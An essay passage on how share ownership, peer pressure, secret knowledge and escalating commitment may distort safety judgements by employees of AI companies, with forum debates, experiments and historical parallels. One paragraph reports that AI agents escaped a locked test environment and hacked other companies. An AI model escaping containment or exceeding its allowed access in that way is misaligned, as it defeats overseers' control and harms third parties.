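These experiments avoid the problem that employees choose their employers, and they used real assets. It is less clear that the changes in participants' views were bad. The Israeli investors became more aware of the economic risks of conflict, and the English ones seem to have become more familiar with markets and less distrustful of them. Some of this is learning, which many participants would presumably endorse on reflection. Shares in Anthropic could similarly lead an employee to follow its competitors and learn true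 things about them. The experiments show that ownership can change people's views, including on moral questions, but not that it does so by making their reasoning worse.

### What a costly safety decision would take from an employee

The sums at AI companies are much larger. One commenter estimated in late 2025 that Anthropic was offering mid-level engineers and researchers about $550,000 a year. Many people hold shares worth far more than that. At the early December 2026 share price, the gross average holding at Anthropic comes to roughly $60 million per employee, though someone with a much smaller holding might have $5 million.

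Suppose that delaying a model for more safety testing would lower the share price by 10%. The company would lose about $150 billion in market value and the employee would lose $500,000. But she doesn't get to decide whether the delay happens. If she holds shares worth H, the price would fall by a fraction d, and her support raises the probability of a delay by p, then supporting it costs her on average

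H × d × p.

The answer depends heavily on her job, as these invented figures show:

| Employee | Holding | Loss if the delay happens | Effect on the probability of a delay | Expected cost of supporting it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Engineer who signs an internal petition | $5 million | $500,000 | 0.01 percentage points | $50 |
| Evaluator who writes the safety report | $5 million | $500,000 | 5 percentage points | $25,000 |
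| Executive with a large say in the decision | $500 million | $50 million | 50 percentage points | $25 million |

The engineer has only a trivial financial reason to keep quiet, and she probably risks more by annoying her manager. The executive has both the largest holding and the most influence, and each increases the effect of the other. A rule about shares would therefore do the most good if it covered senior leaders and the people who judge whether models are safe.

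But the last column measures only the temptation to act badly. The engineer loses $500,000 if the delay happens, whoever causes it, so she has the same reason as the evaluator to hope that the model is already safe. That hope encourages motivated reasoning, even though she has no influence over the delay. The Israeli voters' views changed even though they had almost no influence over the value of their assets. Having no influence may even make the bias worse, because a mistaken belief does her no harm when nobody acts on it.

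### The argument over Joe Carlsmith's shares

People at Anthropic have argued publicly about how pay and company shares affect judgement. In late 2025 Joe Carlsmith, who had worked on AI risk at Open Philanthropy since 2019, announced he was joining the company to help design the character of its model, Claude, and the document that sets out how Claude should behave. He wrote that the technology had a double-digit percentage chance of destroying humanity's future, and that Anthropic might play a part in doing so.

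In the comments, a critic asked why he felt comfortable taking equity. Someone with that job might conclude that further training or release was unsafe, and the critic thought a basic precaution was to make sure they wouldn't lose huge sums by saying so.

Another Anthropic employee thought that his shares barely affected his decisions. He didn't notice them influencing him when he argued internally for things that would cost the company money, and he had found it easy to pledge half of them to charity. He added that he would put more effort into reducing his taxes if money really motivated him. He thought that social and professional surroundings distorted people's views far more, and that choosing to live in Berkeley or San Francisco easily had ten times the effect.

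The reply was that people aren't aware of everything that influences them, so never having thought about the money is poor evidence that it has no effect. The employee accepted that outsiders had no particular reason to believe him. He also listed things he thought did bias him, including his secure, high-status job and the attraction of knowing things outsiders don't. But he remained confident that the value of his shares was a tiny part of his bias.

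The experiments support the critic on self-knowledge. Buyers' agents in the valuation study knew that their role had affected them but still underestimated the effect about thirtyfold. The employee has a better case on the relative importance of money, since in the same study taking a side had a large effect and the form of payment had no detectable effect. His best evidence is what he has done, because colleagues could check whether he really argues for costly measures. But even that shows only that money doesn't always determine his position, and it can't reveal which measures he never thought worth arguing for.

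Even if social pressure is worse, that isn't a reason for him to keep the shares. At an AI company, the shares and social pressure usually push in the same direction, so their effects add up. Another commenter suggested giving up the equity and also planning for colleagues' influence. That seems right if the equity is cheap to give up, but for most people it isn't.

One participant found the discussion strange, and thought that anyone whose judgement could be swayed by company shares when human survival was at stake was the wrong person for the job. The critic replied that it will rarely be obvious that survival is at stake, or that any particular action would help, and that even honourable people rationalise when things are that unclear. This fits the legal experiments, whose designers chose an ambiguous accident because they expected it to produce more bias than a simple case.

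Carlsmith agreed that the conflict of interest was real. He noted that it could distort what people believe, or make a shareholder want something other than what is best for the world. He added that refusing equity wouldn't remove every financial pressure, since someone might keep quiet to protect a cash salary. He decided to accept the shares for now and to reconsider as he learned more about the job. He hoped to arrange his finances so that he would be comfortable if he left or if the shares lost their value.

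He said openly that his reasons were only partly altruistic. The money could go to good causes or fund his own projects. It would also give him security and freedom in later career choices, and help him support his family and perhaps raise children. His position is harder to dismiss than a claim to be immune to bias, because he admits the bias and argues that the benefits may outweigh it. But he has to weigh those benefits while expecting to receive them. If he revisits the question later, he will have more vested shares and so more to give up.

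He was unsure what rule the companies should adopt. They could replace shares with cash of equal value, either for everyone or only for safety staff. If safety staff took a large pay cut instead, the work would attract fewer researchers who care about both safety and money, a group he thought included many strong researchers. Paying safety staff the same amount in cash avoids this problem, so it looks like the best of these options for people who evaluate models, though it doesn't remove the bias that comes from working for the company.

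Owning shares may also affect whether other people believe employees. When employees warn about extinction, outsiders often reply that they are advertising how powerful their product is, and someone with no shares can answer that more easily. Inside the company, shares may help, because an employee who asks colleagues to accept a costly delay is more persuasive if she will lose money too.

### Does pledging the shares to charity help?

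Giving the shares away seems to solve the problem while keeping the benefits. According to the employee in the exchange, Anthropic encourages this by matching donations. It gives three dollars for each dollar that relatively early staff donate, on up to half of their equity, and one dollar for each dollar that later staff donate, on up to a quarter of theirs.

Consider an early employee with $10 million in shares who pledges half. She keeps $5 million, and charities are due to receive her other $5 million plus a match of $15 million. If the match also rises and falls with the share price, then a 10% fall now costs her $500,000 instead of $1 million, but it costs her chosen charities $2 million. Let w be how much she cares about a dollar for charity compared with a dollar of her own. Her stake in the company was worth 10 to her, in millions, when she planned to keep everything for herself.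 It is now worth

5 + 20w,

which is more than 10 whenever w is above one quarter. For a later employee on the less generous terms the sum is 7.5 + 5w, and the threshold is one half. A committed altruist could easily be above either.

A pledge to donate makes an employee care less about what she could buy for herself and more about what her donations could do. This may be an improvement, but it gives her a respectable reason to want the company to do well, and people are likely to be less suspicious of a motive they are proud of. An employee who catches herself thinking about a new kitchen during a safety review will probably notice that something is wrong, but she may not if she is thinking about children who would get malaria nets.

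The employee in the exchange acknowledged that pledged money is still a source of bias, but said his own shares add very little to it, because his colleagues hold vastly more and many of them want to fund the same things. Even if he owned nothing, he said, he would still have about 99% of his charitable reason to want Anthropic to succeed. That is a fair defence of his own choice, but it also implies that an altruistic employee who refused equity would still have a conflict of interest. The same reasoning applies to people outside the company whose charities expect the donations.

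The bias from a pledge would end if the charity sold the shares and their later price no longer mattered to it. Until then, the value of the donation depends on the company's success. The employee in the exchange had made a legally binding pledge but had not yet been able to sell any shares, and the lock-up after Anthropic's listing prevents many shares from being sold until well into 2027.

### The OpenAI staff letter of November 2023

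The best-known case of AI employees acting together when a lot of money was at stake came after OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, on 17 November 2023. The board said he had not been consistently candid with it. Within days, more than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and reinstated him. Altman returned as chief executive in less than a week.

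When Altman was dismissed, staff were expecting to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at around $86 billion, roughly three times its value early that year. His dismissal put the sale in doubt, so money is an obvious explanation for the letter, though it may not be the only one.

Loyalty would also explain why employees signed the letter. Many of them had worked with Altman for years, and the board gave them very little explanation for removing him. They may also have feared that the company would collapse. In the letter, they complained that the board had told OpenAI's leaders that letting the company be destroyed could be consistent with its mission. The board's position wasn't absurd, because the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI was supposed to put humanity's interests before investors'. But an employee could sincerely think that sending hundreds of researchers to Microsoft would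 make AI more dangerous, and some people who worried a great deal about safety signed.

These explanations are hard to separate because they predict the same behaviour. If the company had collapsed, employees would have lost their shares, their team and their research. Microsoft's offer to match their pay doesn't show which explanation is right either. It made leaving less costly, but most signatories presumably hoped the threat would work and they would never have to leave.

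Signing also carried little risk once most colleagues had signed, and refusing may have felt risky if Altman was about to return. The letter is therefore weak evidence of what any one person believed or would have sacrificed. A better test would be whether recent hires with nothing to sell signed less often than people with millions of dollars in the deal. No public breakdown of the signatures by shareholding exists, and because more than nine in ten employees signed, even a complete one would include few refusals to compare.

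## How colleagues and secret knowledge affect belief

The Anthropic employee who played down the effect of his shares thought that people's social and professional surroundings distorted their views far more. Evidence on this includes randomised experiments on debaters and bankers, and testimony from employees of AI companies. The best-known account of how secrecy affects people comes from the Vietnam War.

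### Four ways colleagues can change a belief

Suppose a safety researcher comes to trust her company's tests. Her colleagues may have shown her evidence like Ruth's, or sighed at her objections until she gave them up, as Tom's did. She may have begun to think of the company as "we", so that an attack on its tests feels like an attack on her. Or she may have spent two years explaining the tests to customers and talked herself into believing in them. These processes predict different things:

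| Process | What sets it off | Which beliefs change | What happens if she leaves |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Learning from informed colleagues | Evidence or an argument, which she can usually name | Those the evidence bears on, in whichever direction it points | The belief stays |
| Conforming to avoid friction | Disapproval, or the expectation of it | First what she says aloud, and perhaps later what she thinks | She speaks freely again, and any doubts she still has come out |
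| Taking on the company's identity | Thinking of herself as a member | Anything that makes the company look good or bad, including work she knows little about | The belief weakens as the company stops being "we" |
| Persuading herself by arguing the company's case | Having to defend a position | The positions she has had to defend | The belief lasts until she has reason to argue something else |

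The last column is the easiest to check, but it can mislead. In one second-hand account, a commenter on an online forum described a friend at OpenAI who concluded, after a lot of soul-searching, that their alignment work there was good. A few months after quitting, the friend was aghast at concerns they had previously dismissed. If evidence had led the friend to dismiss those concerns, leaving the company shouldn't have revived them. But people who leave a company also find new colleagues, who may be hostile to the old one, so the friend could have been conforming to a new group when they changed their mind.

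Learning from colleagues can go wrong too, even when everyone is honest and nobody feels any pressure. For example, a newcomer might put the risk of a catastrophe at 30% while her nine teammates all put it at 5%. If each of the ten moves a tenth of the way towards the average of the other nine every month, the gap between the newcomer and her teammates shrinks by a ninth each month. After a year she is at about 13% and they are at about 7%, and eventually they all settle at 7.5%.

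The simple average of 7.5% is reasonable if all ten people worked out their estimates separately from equally good evidence. But if the nine took theirs from one senior researcher, the team has only two independent opinions, which average 17.5%. The newcomer can't easily tell which is the case from hearing the nine agree over lunch, and it would be awkward to ask each of them for their reasons.

A common reason for joining is the hope of making the company more cautious from within. One person who argued for taking these jobs accepted that newcomers "will be corrupted" by peer pressure, but thought that they would also pull the company towards taking extinction seriously. Both effects occur in the example, where the newcomer loses 22.5 percentage points of worry and her nine teammates gain 2.5 each, so the total stays the same. But the example assumes that everyone listens to each other equally,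 and new employees usually listen to senior colleagues more than senior colleagues listen to them.

### Debaters who argued a side chosen at random

Self-persuasion has the strongest experimental support of the four, because debating competitions randomly assign people the side they argue. Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2022), in *Self-Persuasion*, studied experienced debaters at international competitions. The debaters learn shortly before they speak whether they will argue for or against a topical motion. The researchers asked them about facts relevant to the motion and paid them for accurate answers.

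The debaters' factual beliefs shifted towards whatever helped their side, and they became more confident in their position. The shift appeared before the debate started, so preparing to argue was enough to cause it. It persisted after an hour of exchanging arguments with the other side. Paying the debaters ten times as much for accuracy did not remove it either, which suggests that they believed what they said. The effects were smaller than those in laboratory experiments.

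*Self-Persuasion* (2019), an earlier version of the study, reported that debaters' attitudes also changed, as they became more willing to donate to causes that fitted their side. The summary of the published version mentions only factual beliefs and confidence. The study is therefore better evidence that arguing a case changes people's factual beliefs than that it changes their values.

Debaters know their side was assigned at random, are used to arguing both sides, and can forget the motion once the debate is over. An employee who explains her company's policies to legislators argues the same side for years and thinks she chose it on the merits. These differences could make the effect much larger for her, but the experiment didn't follow anyone over years, and she also has years to come across evidence that she is wrong.

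If self-persuasion matters at AI companies, it should affect people who regularly defend the company more than an engineer who makes chips run faster and never discusses safety. The people who defend it include policy and communications staff, recruiters, and the researchers who write the case for releasing a model. If beliefs changed because staff identify with the company, there would be no reason to expect this difference, since the engineer may be as proud of the company as the recruiter. A company could test this by surveying both groups when they arrive and again two years later.

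People who spend their careers warning about AI also argue for one side, and nothing in the debating results suggests that they are less affected by doing so.

### Bankers reminded of their jobs

The best-known experiment on professional identity is *Business culture and dishonesty in the banking industry*, by Alain Cohn, Ernst Fehr and Michel André Maréchal (2014). They asked 128 employees of a large international bank to toss a coin ten times in private and report the results, with $20 at stake on each toss. Beforehand, some answered questions about their work at the bank, and the others about everyday matters such as how much television they watched.

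Nobody could tell whether a particular banker had lied, but honest reports should average 50% winning tosses. The bankers who had been thinking about television reported 51.6%. Those who had been thinking about their jobs reported 58.2%, which means they reported about 16% of their losing tosses as wins (8.2 out of every 50). Employees in other industries did not cheat more when the researchers reminded them of their work. Cohn and his colleagues blamed the culture of banking. Dishonest people choosing to become bankers would not explain the difference between the two groups, because the researchers chose at random which bankers got the questions about work.

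Zoe Rahwan, Erez Yoeli and Barbara Fasolo (2019) repeated the experiment with bankers in the Middle East and the Asia-Pacific region, and found no significant increase in cheating. The first bank may have had an unusually bad culture. The original result may also have been partly luck. With roughly 64 people in each group, and treating every toss as independent, the gap of 6.6 percentage points is only a little more than twice its standard error. The true standard error is probably larger, because a person who lies about one toss is likely to lie about others.

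This experiment is weak evidence that a job at an AI company corrupts people through their identity. It measured lying for money, not beliefs, and the reminder of the job worked within minutes, so it may have worn off as quickly. But it illustrates that the effect of identity depends on what the group admires. At a company whose staff take pride in admitting problems, a reminder of the job might make an employee more candid.

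People may also change to be accepted. C. S. Lewis described this in *The Inner Ring*, a lecture he gave to London students in 1944. He said that most institutions have an unofficial circle that people badly want to enter. In his account, someone a newcomer would like to know better casually suggests, over a drink or coffee, that they do something slightly wrong. The newcomer goes along because he can't bear to be shut out again. Lewis was giving moral advice and offered no data, but an AI company could have a similar circle, perhaps the people who get to try the next model first.

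### Leo Gao's account of safety research at the companies

The most specific testimony about these effects comes from Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher whom Axios identifies as a member of OpenAI's technical staff (*AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). He set the direction of the project described in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025), which trained models with most of their internal connections set to zero so that people could trace how the models work.

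In 2026 Gao wrote on an online forum that thinking about safety research at the companies is "extremely distorted", and that people should consider this when deciding where to work. When readers asked for examples, he listed several:

- Safety researchers have an incentive to work on capabilities, on things that are useful for capabilities, or on things that can go into the product.
- If a method already works, they have an incentive not to think too hard about how it might eventually fail.
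- They come to think that it is good for the company to go faster and win. Gao considers Anthropic especially bad in this respect.
- They trust what they can see much more than abstract arguments. Gao would like the forum's readers to do this slightly more, but thinks that too much of it is also bad.
- They easily justify their work by the tiny improvement it makes to something very big, and neglect more ambitious projects.
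- They overestimate the value of what people inside the companies know, and think that work done elsewhere is irrelevant.

Some of these effects have more to do with incentives than with colleagues. Wanting the company to win looks most like a result of identifying with it, though owning shares would produce the same wish. The preference for visible evidence could be a good habit learned from good engineers. It becomes dangerous when a failure would appear only in models that nobody has built yet, because there would be no visible evidence until it was too late.

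Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, may be an example of someone who finds an incident more convincing than an argument. Warnings about AI safety had circulated for a decade when OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its own AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two other companies. According to Axios, Altman called this the first security breach he had experienced "viscerally", and later said that the pace of development might have to slow. He may have had other reasons for saying this.

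### Checking Gao's claim against forecasts

Gao also suggested observing some of the distortion by looking at how typical employees mispredict the world. He says they often underpredict both progress in capabilities and frightening alignment failures, and he doesn't think this is a coincidence. Looking at predictions is a good idea because everyone can see when a forecast has clearly failed, whereas an argument about who is biased may never be settled.

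Two Google employees have admitted to the first kind of error. Both signed the July 2026 petition for tools to slow AI development, and *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) preserves a copy of the signatures and comments. Matthew Rahtz wrote that recent progress had shocked him, even after three years of evaluating what AI can do. Stephanie Chan wrote that progress had surprised her every few months in recent years, however often she updated her predictions. But people who feel this way are more likely to sign such a petition, so Rahtz and Chan may not be typical.

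Someone replying to Gao pointed out that many people outside the companies also underpredict capabilities. The error is evidence of distortion only if employees do worse than similar outsiders, or perhaps if they do no better, since having seen unreleased models should give them an advantage. A financial motive would lead employees to overpredict capabilities, because those who hold shares have a reason to hope for fast progress. Distrust of abstract arguments better explains why they underpredict, because a forecast of rapid progress relies on extending a trend beyond anything people have seen. Underpredicting alignment failures fits all of the suspected biases, so that half of the check is more useful.

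A proper test would need hundreds of people from each group unless the difference between employees and outside experts was large. If 60% of outside experts and 70% of employees underpredicted alignment failures, a study would need about 350 people from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the figure for employees were 80%, it would need about 80 from each group. Gao, writing as leogao, made a similar estimate for his own survey of whether people at an AI conference knew the term "AGI". He said that an 80% chance of detecting a rise of ten percentage points would require about 400 people in each year, and concluded that anecdotes are very unreliable.

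Those numbers are optimistic because they depend on people's errors being independent. One surprising incident can make hundreds of forecasts wrong at once, so the study would need many separate questions as well as many people. Gao's impression of the median employee presumably comes from colleagues he happens to know. By his own standard, an impression formed that way could reveal a very large difference but not a moderate one.

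### The replies to Gao

One reader agreed with Gao but worried that the forum's readers would automatically applaud a claim like his. This reader said that outsiders find it hard to tell how distorted thinking at the companies is, and that employees can say almost the same thing about the forum, so people end up believing whichever side they already trusted. The reader guessed that distortion is much worse inside the companies, and that a reasonable person with no stake and plenty of time to investigate would agree. Others replied that Gao works at one of the companies, so his report is first-hand evidence however much the audience likes it.

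Another reply said that if thinking at the companies is distorted, we should expect people there not to notice. That is true, but they would also notice no distortion if there were none, so their not noticing one supports neither view.

Gao said that the forum has its own distortions, in roughly the opposite direction, though he thinks it is much closer to sane. He advised spending time in both places and trying to correct for both. The reader who had raised the worry about applause disliked this reasoning, which they had often seen people at Anthropic use. They objected that anyone can seem moderate by choosing which two extremes to stand between. Gao replied that he doesn't favour the middle in general, and wouldn't advise anyone to split their time between atheists and the religious.

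Gao's advice is still useful for hearing objections that one group never raises, but it gives no reason to think that the truth lies halfway between the two groups. Outsiders are also hard to use as a comparison because the groups aren't really separate. According to one commenter, more than half of the talent in AI safety works at frontier developers, and the whole field's sense of how hard alignment is depends heavily on them. Outsiders who get their opinions from employees will share their mistakes, so a survey comparing the two groups would understate the distortion.

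Gao's freedom to write this while working at OpenAI is evidence against the simplest account of conformity. In an earlier exchange about banning or pausing AI development, another participant opposed a ban and disagreed with several of Gao's statements, but thought it important that OpenAI's employees feel free to speak about such things. They may since have become less free to do so. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, the three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October 2026, wrote in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that the way OpenAI handled their dismissal had made former colleagues afraid to speak.

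The July petition is weaker evidence of employees' independence than it looks. The 867 named signatories on the early list that akrolsmir copied include Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist. Altman also said that OpenAI had helped shape the wording, so employees who signed were agreeing with their bosses. More notably, 267 people still signed anonymously, and Swante Scholz of Google wrote under his own name that he worried his company was contributing to a race that made catastrophe more likely.

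### Ellsberg's warning to Kissinger

In response to Gao's complaint that employees overrate inside knowledge, someone in the discussion posted a warning that Daniel Ellsberg gave Henry Kissinger in late 1968, when Kissinger was about to become President Nixon's national security adviser. Ellsberg, an analyst who had worked on Vietnam policy at the Pentagon and later leaked its secret history of the war, told Kissinger what access to highly secret information would do to him.

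Ellsberg said that once Kissinger got used to reading secret intelligence every day, he would forget he had ever lived without it. He would be aware only that he had it and most other people didn't, and they would seem like fools to him. After two or three years, he would discover that the secret material leaves out a great deal, is often inaccurate, and can mislead people as badly as a newspaper can.

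Before then, however, Ellsberg told Kissinger, he would "become incapable of learning from most people in the world", however much experience they had in their own fields. Whenever someone without a clearance gave him advice, he would wonder whether they would say the same if they knew what he knew. This is so tiring that people eventually stop listening. Kissinger would also have to hide what he knew from people without clearances, so he would begin to treat them as an audience to manage.

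Ellsberg said he had seen this in his superiors, his colleagues and himself. He met Kissinger again after the American invasion of Cambodia in 1970 and urged him to read the secret history. Kissinger asked whether there was really anything to learn from it, since his administration made policy very differently. At one point he dismissed other people's views because they hadn't had clearances. This fits the warning, but the account is Ellsberg's, and a powerful official has other reasons to ignore his critics.

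Ellsberg's mechanism differs from the four social processes because it doesn't require pressure from colleagues or a wish to belong. Secret knowledge leads employees to dismiss outsiders who could correct their mistakes. For example, an employee might ignore an outsider's warning that a safety method will fail because the outsider hasn't seen an unpublished result, even though that result may be irrelevant to the warning.

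Parts of this fit AI companies well, because their staff do know important things that others don't. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic disclosed that an unreleased model could find security flaws that had gone undetected in widely used software for nearly two decades, as Axios reported. Anyone who had seen the results earlier was right to discount what outsiders said about the model's hacking ability, but not their views on whether the company should have built it, because the secret results don't settle that question.

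One participant in the forum discussion said Ellsberg's words were "bang on accurate" to their own experience, and added that the vast majority of employees have been at these companies for less than two or three years. If Ellsberg's timing applies, most staff have had time to become dismissive but not to discover how little they can learn from the secrets.

Secrecy can also change what employees consider normal. The reader who worried about applause suggested that employees call their released models very well aligned because the private ones they work with are much worse. Such an employee has more evidence than the public and is neither lying nor ignoring it, but seeing the worse models has lowered her standard for alignment.

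Internal explanations are another kind of secret. When a company appears to break a promise, its leaders often explain the decision to staff in more detail than they give the public, and staff come away satisfied. If leaders can give a convincing explanation for 95% of their good decisions and 80% of their bad ones, an employee who starts out 50% confident that a decision was good should be only 54% confident after hearing a convincing explanation. Leaders can give convincing explanations for bad decisions without deceiving anyone. When someone suggested that Anthropic's leaders might be deceiving people, another person replied that it was much more plausible that they mean well and report things selectively in ordinary, self-serving ways.

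Other parts of Ellsberg's warning fit AI developers less well. Many AI secrets don't last, because outsiders can test a model once it is released. Employees can then see whether their private information was as important as it felt. Safety researchers also publish papers, go to conferences and argue with strangers online, whereas Kissinger could hardly discuss intelligence reports so openly. And an employee of one frontier developer is an outsider at all the others. A researcher at Anthropic who believes that OpenAI is reckless can't see OpenAI's private information, so she should be able to imagine how Anthropic looks to someone who has never worked there.

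## How commitments change while beliefs stay the same

An employee can continue to fear AI despite the pay, the colleagues and the secrecy, and still end up doing work she once ruled out. Her fear stays the same, but she changes her mind about what she should do about it. The evidence comes from laboratory experiments on people who stick with past choices, the testimony of two scientists who left their projects, and one company policy change that staff had to respond to publicly.

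### How small steps add up

Suppose Nadia joins a frontier developer to test models for dangerous behaviour. She thinks there is a 20% chance that AI ends in catastrophe. She has two rules: she won't help make models more powerful, and she will leave if the company releases a model that fails her team's tests.

Her role widens first. Her tests need models that can follow long instructions, so she helps the training team fix one that can't. The fix makes the next model more capable overall, and the training team asks for her help again. By her second year she spends two days a week on training. She would have refused a capabilities role, but nobody offered her one, and each request was only slightly bigger than the last.

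Then the company releases a model whose test results are unclear. Nadia's rule was about a model that fails, and she now reads it narrowly, although when she made it she would probably have wanted to leave over an unclear result too. Any short rule leaves some cases undecided, so this isn't quite cheating, but she is deciding this case when a broader reading would mean leaving a job she likes.

She has also put two years into a set of tests that only she fully understands, and leaving would seem to waste that work. Finally, she concludes that if everyone like her left, a less careful company would get to powerful AI first. She now sees training models as part of keeping the world safe. She still puts the chance of catastrophe at 20%, so a survey of employees' fears would show no change in her.

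### Experiments on sticking with a choice

Escalating commitment is psychologists' term for putting more into a failing course of action because one chose it. In Barry Staw's classic 1976 experiment, 240 business students played an executive with research money to spend. Some chose which of two divisions should get $10 million, and the others read that a predecessor had chosen. Each student then learned that the chosen division had done well or badly, and divided another $20 million between the two. Students who had picked a division that did badly gave it about $13 million on average, while the other three groups gave the chosen division between about $8 million and $9.5 million. Staw thought that people were trying to justify their first decision.

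Later researchers have had mixed success in repeating this. Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers (2021), in *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection*, found no escalation among 365 participants, who invested more in the more promising projects. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), a preregistered study, found partial support for Staw.

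Some evidence also suggests that people stick with a choice because of the effort they have already put into it. In *Evaluating the Sunk Cost Effect*, Ronayne, Sgroi and Tuckwell (2020) had people work to earn a lottery and then offered to swap it for a plainly better one. About 23% kept the worse lottery. People's tendency to overvalue what they own explained only about a third of the effect.

Effort already spent probably keeps some people in their jobs, but most of the participants in that experiment switched. It is also easy to mistake a good reason to stay for reluctance to waste past effort. Nadia's two years are gone whether she stays or leaves, but if three more months of work would give the company tests that catch dangerous models, she has a good reason to stay that long, and so would someone who had joined yesterday.

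### The race argument, premise by premise

The race argument is different from the other steps because it may be correct. It also appeals most to people who are afraid, since the more dangerous AI is, the more it matters who builds it. For an individual employee it needs five premises, and each has a serious reply:

1. Other companies will build dangerous AI about as soon whether or not this one does. The reply is that companies race partly because of each other. One more strong competitor attracts investment and gives its rivals a reason to hurry, and staff at every company can use the same argument about the others. Defenders answer that some rivals would treat a pause as an opportunity and wouldn't slow down in return.
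2. This company is more careful than whoever would take its place. But being careful consists in what a company does. If it matches a reckless rival's speed by skipping the same precautions, it is no longer the careful one.
3. A careful company can make AI safer from the front, through research on the strongest models and by setting an example. Anthropic's safety policy is decent evidence for this, because eleven other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. The difficulty is that rivals can copy a weaker policy too, and that safety research has to improve faster than the models do.
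4. No better option is available. The reply is that racing and closing down aren't the only choices, since a company can also campaign for rules that slow everyone. Williams and Freund think that Anthropic's own reasoning calls for this, and that its efforts lag behind its reasoning, though they recognise that the political climate is difficult.
5. If the company should race, this employee should help it. That doesn't follow. Someone equally good might take her job, in which case she adds little to the company's lead, and she might do more for safety elsewhere. Some people also think it is wrong to impose a risk of extinction on others even if someone else would do it anyway.

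The first three premises can be put into numbers. Let r be the risk of catastrophe if a rival gets to powerful AI first and c the risk if the careful company does. Suppose that by racing the careful company gains a probability q of being first, and that the extra competition adds s to the risk whoever wins. Racing then reduces the total risk only if

q × (r − c) > s.

With r at 30%, c at 20% and q at 25%, the company removes 2.5 percentage points of risk by racing. If its presence also adds three points by leaving everyone less time, it increases the risk overall. But if its staff believe the rival's risk is 50%, they will put the benefit at 7.5 points, and racing will look clearly right. The conclusion depends heavily on how reckless the rivals are, which employees mostly have to judge from outside.

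### When the argument is an excuse

Accepting the race argument is a reasoned change if the employee has learned something that supports one of its premises, such as that a rival released a model without testing it. She should also be able to name something that would change her mind back, such as the rival adopting her employer's tests.

The argument looks more like an excuse if Nadia already knew everything in it when she ruled the work out. She knew about the other companies when she joined. If she rejected the argument then and accepts it now, she should be able to say what is new, and "I have a job I like" doesn't bear on whether the argument is true.

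She could also imagine a researcher at a rival company defending that company in the same words. If she would find them unconvincing, she needs evidence that her own company is more careful. And if she believes that only the lack of regulation forces her company to race, she should strongly want regulation, even when it would cost the company money. If someone uses the argument to justify building but ignores everything else it implies, the argument probably isn't their reason for building.

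An argument can be sound even when an employee uses it as an excuse. Tom could have been right about the release schedule.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon, a researcher who publicly resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, rejected the race argument but shared the fears of colleagues who accept it. He had worked on making models more capable through pretraining, the stage at which a company first trains a model on huge amounts of text.

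He was in a better position to judge OpenAI than Anthropic, where he had spent only four months. If his contrast between the two companies is right, the typical OpenAI employee hasn't absorbed the danger. The typical Anthropic employee has, but she feels "locked in a race to get there first", in words Nolan quoted, and doesn't think her fear requires her to stop.

Anthropic's staff must stay for six months before any of their shares vest, and Coxon left two months short of that. He told Axios' *Scoop* that he therefore had nothing to gain from raising Anthropic's valuation. He still held shares in OpenAI, which in theory gave him an interest in damaging Anthropic, but he criticised both companies in the same post. According to CTech, he also argued that preventing a global race might eventually require a temporary ban on improving models, which would be unlikely to help OpenAI's share price.

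Coxon also said that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. His complaint was that people under pressure to race eventually have to cut corners or skip steps in overseeing their models. He told Axios that there sometimes seemed to be "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which helped to justify pushing ahead. That is a criticism of how people at the company estimate r. As The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* points out, he didn't call the safety work fake, but he thought it was inadequate given the pressure around it.

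The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Coxon left the industry and urged other staff to rethink their work. According to *I Agree With Jacob*, a post on a software blog (paddo, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed, and published a plan to keep building. Other Anthropic staff endorsed Coxon's account of the danger and stayed. So people with similar fears reached opposite conclusions about what to do. Coxon's departure fits the idea that leaving is easier before someone has invested much in a company, but one resignation can't establish that, and he gave up a three-year career.

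### Joseph Rotblat and the scientists who stayed

The physicist Joseph Rotblat had faced a similar choice while working on the atomic bomb. *Leaving the Manhatten Project* (Miller, 2005) quotes part of a 1985 article in which Rotblat recalled convincing himself that the only way to stop Germany from using a bomb was to have one too and threaten to retaliate. He never imagined that his own side would use it.

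In March 1944, at Los Alamos, Joseph Rotblat was shocked to hear General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, say over dinner that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. In an interview quoted in *Joseph Rotblat*, he explained that he kept working, unhappily, because the Germans might still find a shortcut to the bomb. Towards the end of the year he learned that the Germans had abandoned their bomb project, and he asked to go home. He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Joseph Rotblat’s Interview* describes him as the only scientist who left the Manhattan Project for moral reasons.

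Many of his colleagues had also joined mainly because of Germany, and he wondered why they stayed. Rotblat, in *Rotblat Account*, an extract from the 1985 article, lists the reasons they gave:

- Most often it was curiosity. They wanted to find out whether the calculations were right, and thought that the debate about using the bomb should wait until after the test.
- Others wanted to wait until the war with Japan was over, because the bomb might save American lives by ending it quickly.
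- Some agreed that the project should have stopped, but feared that taking a stand would damage their careers.

Rotblat considered these people a minority with a social conscience. He thought most scientists were content to let others decide how to use their work.

Saving lives in the war with Japan was a new purpose, and a scientist could have adopted it after careful thought and stood by it later. Curiosity is a weaker defence because it explains why someone would want to stay but not why anyone should build the bomb. In both cases, people lost their original reason for joining and put off deciding whether to leave, much as Nadia did with her rule.

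Rotblat was recalling events from forty years earlier, and he wasn't a neutral judge of those who stayed. The head of intelligence at Los Alamos had also forbidden him to tell anyone why he was leaving, so he had to piece together his colleagues' reasons for staying from earlier and later conversations. Because of that order, they never heard his case for leaving, whereas Coxon's post had more than 150 million views within days, according to Fortune (2026). Rotblat also wrote that he could not guarantee he would behave differently if a similar situation arose.

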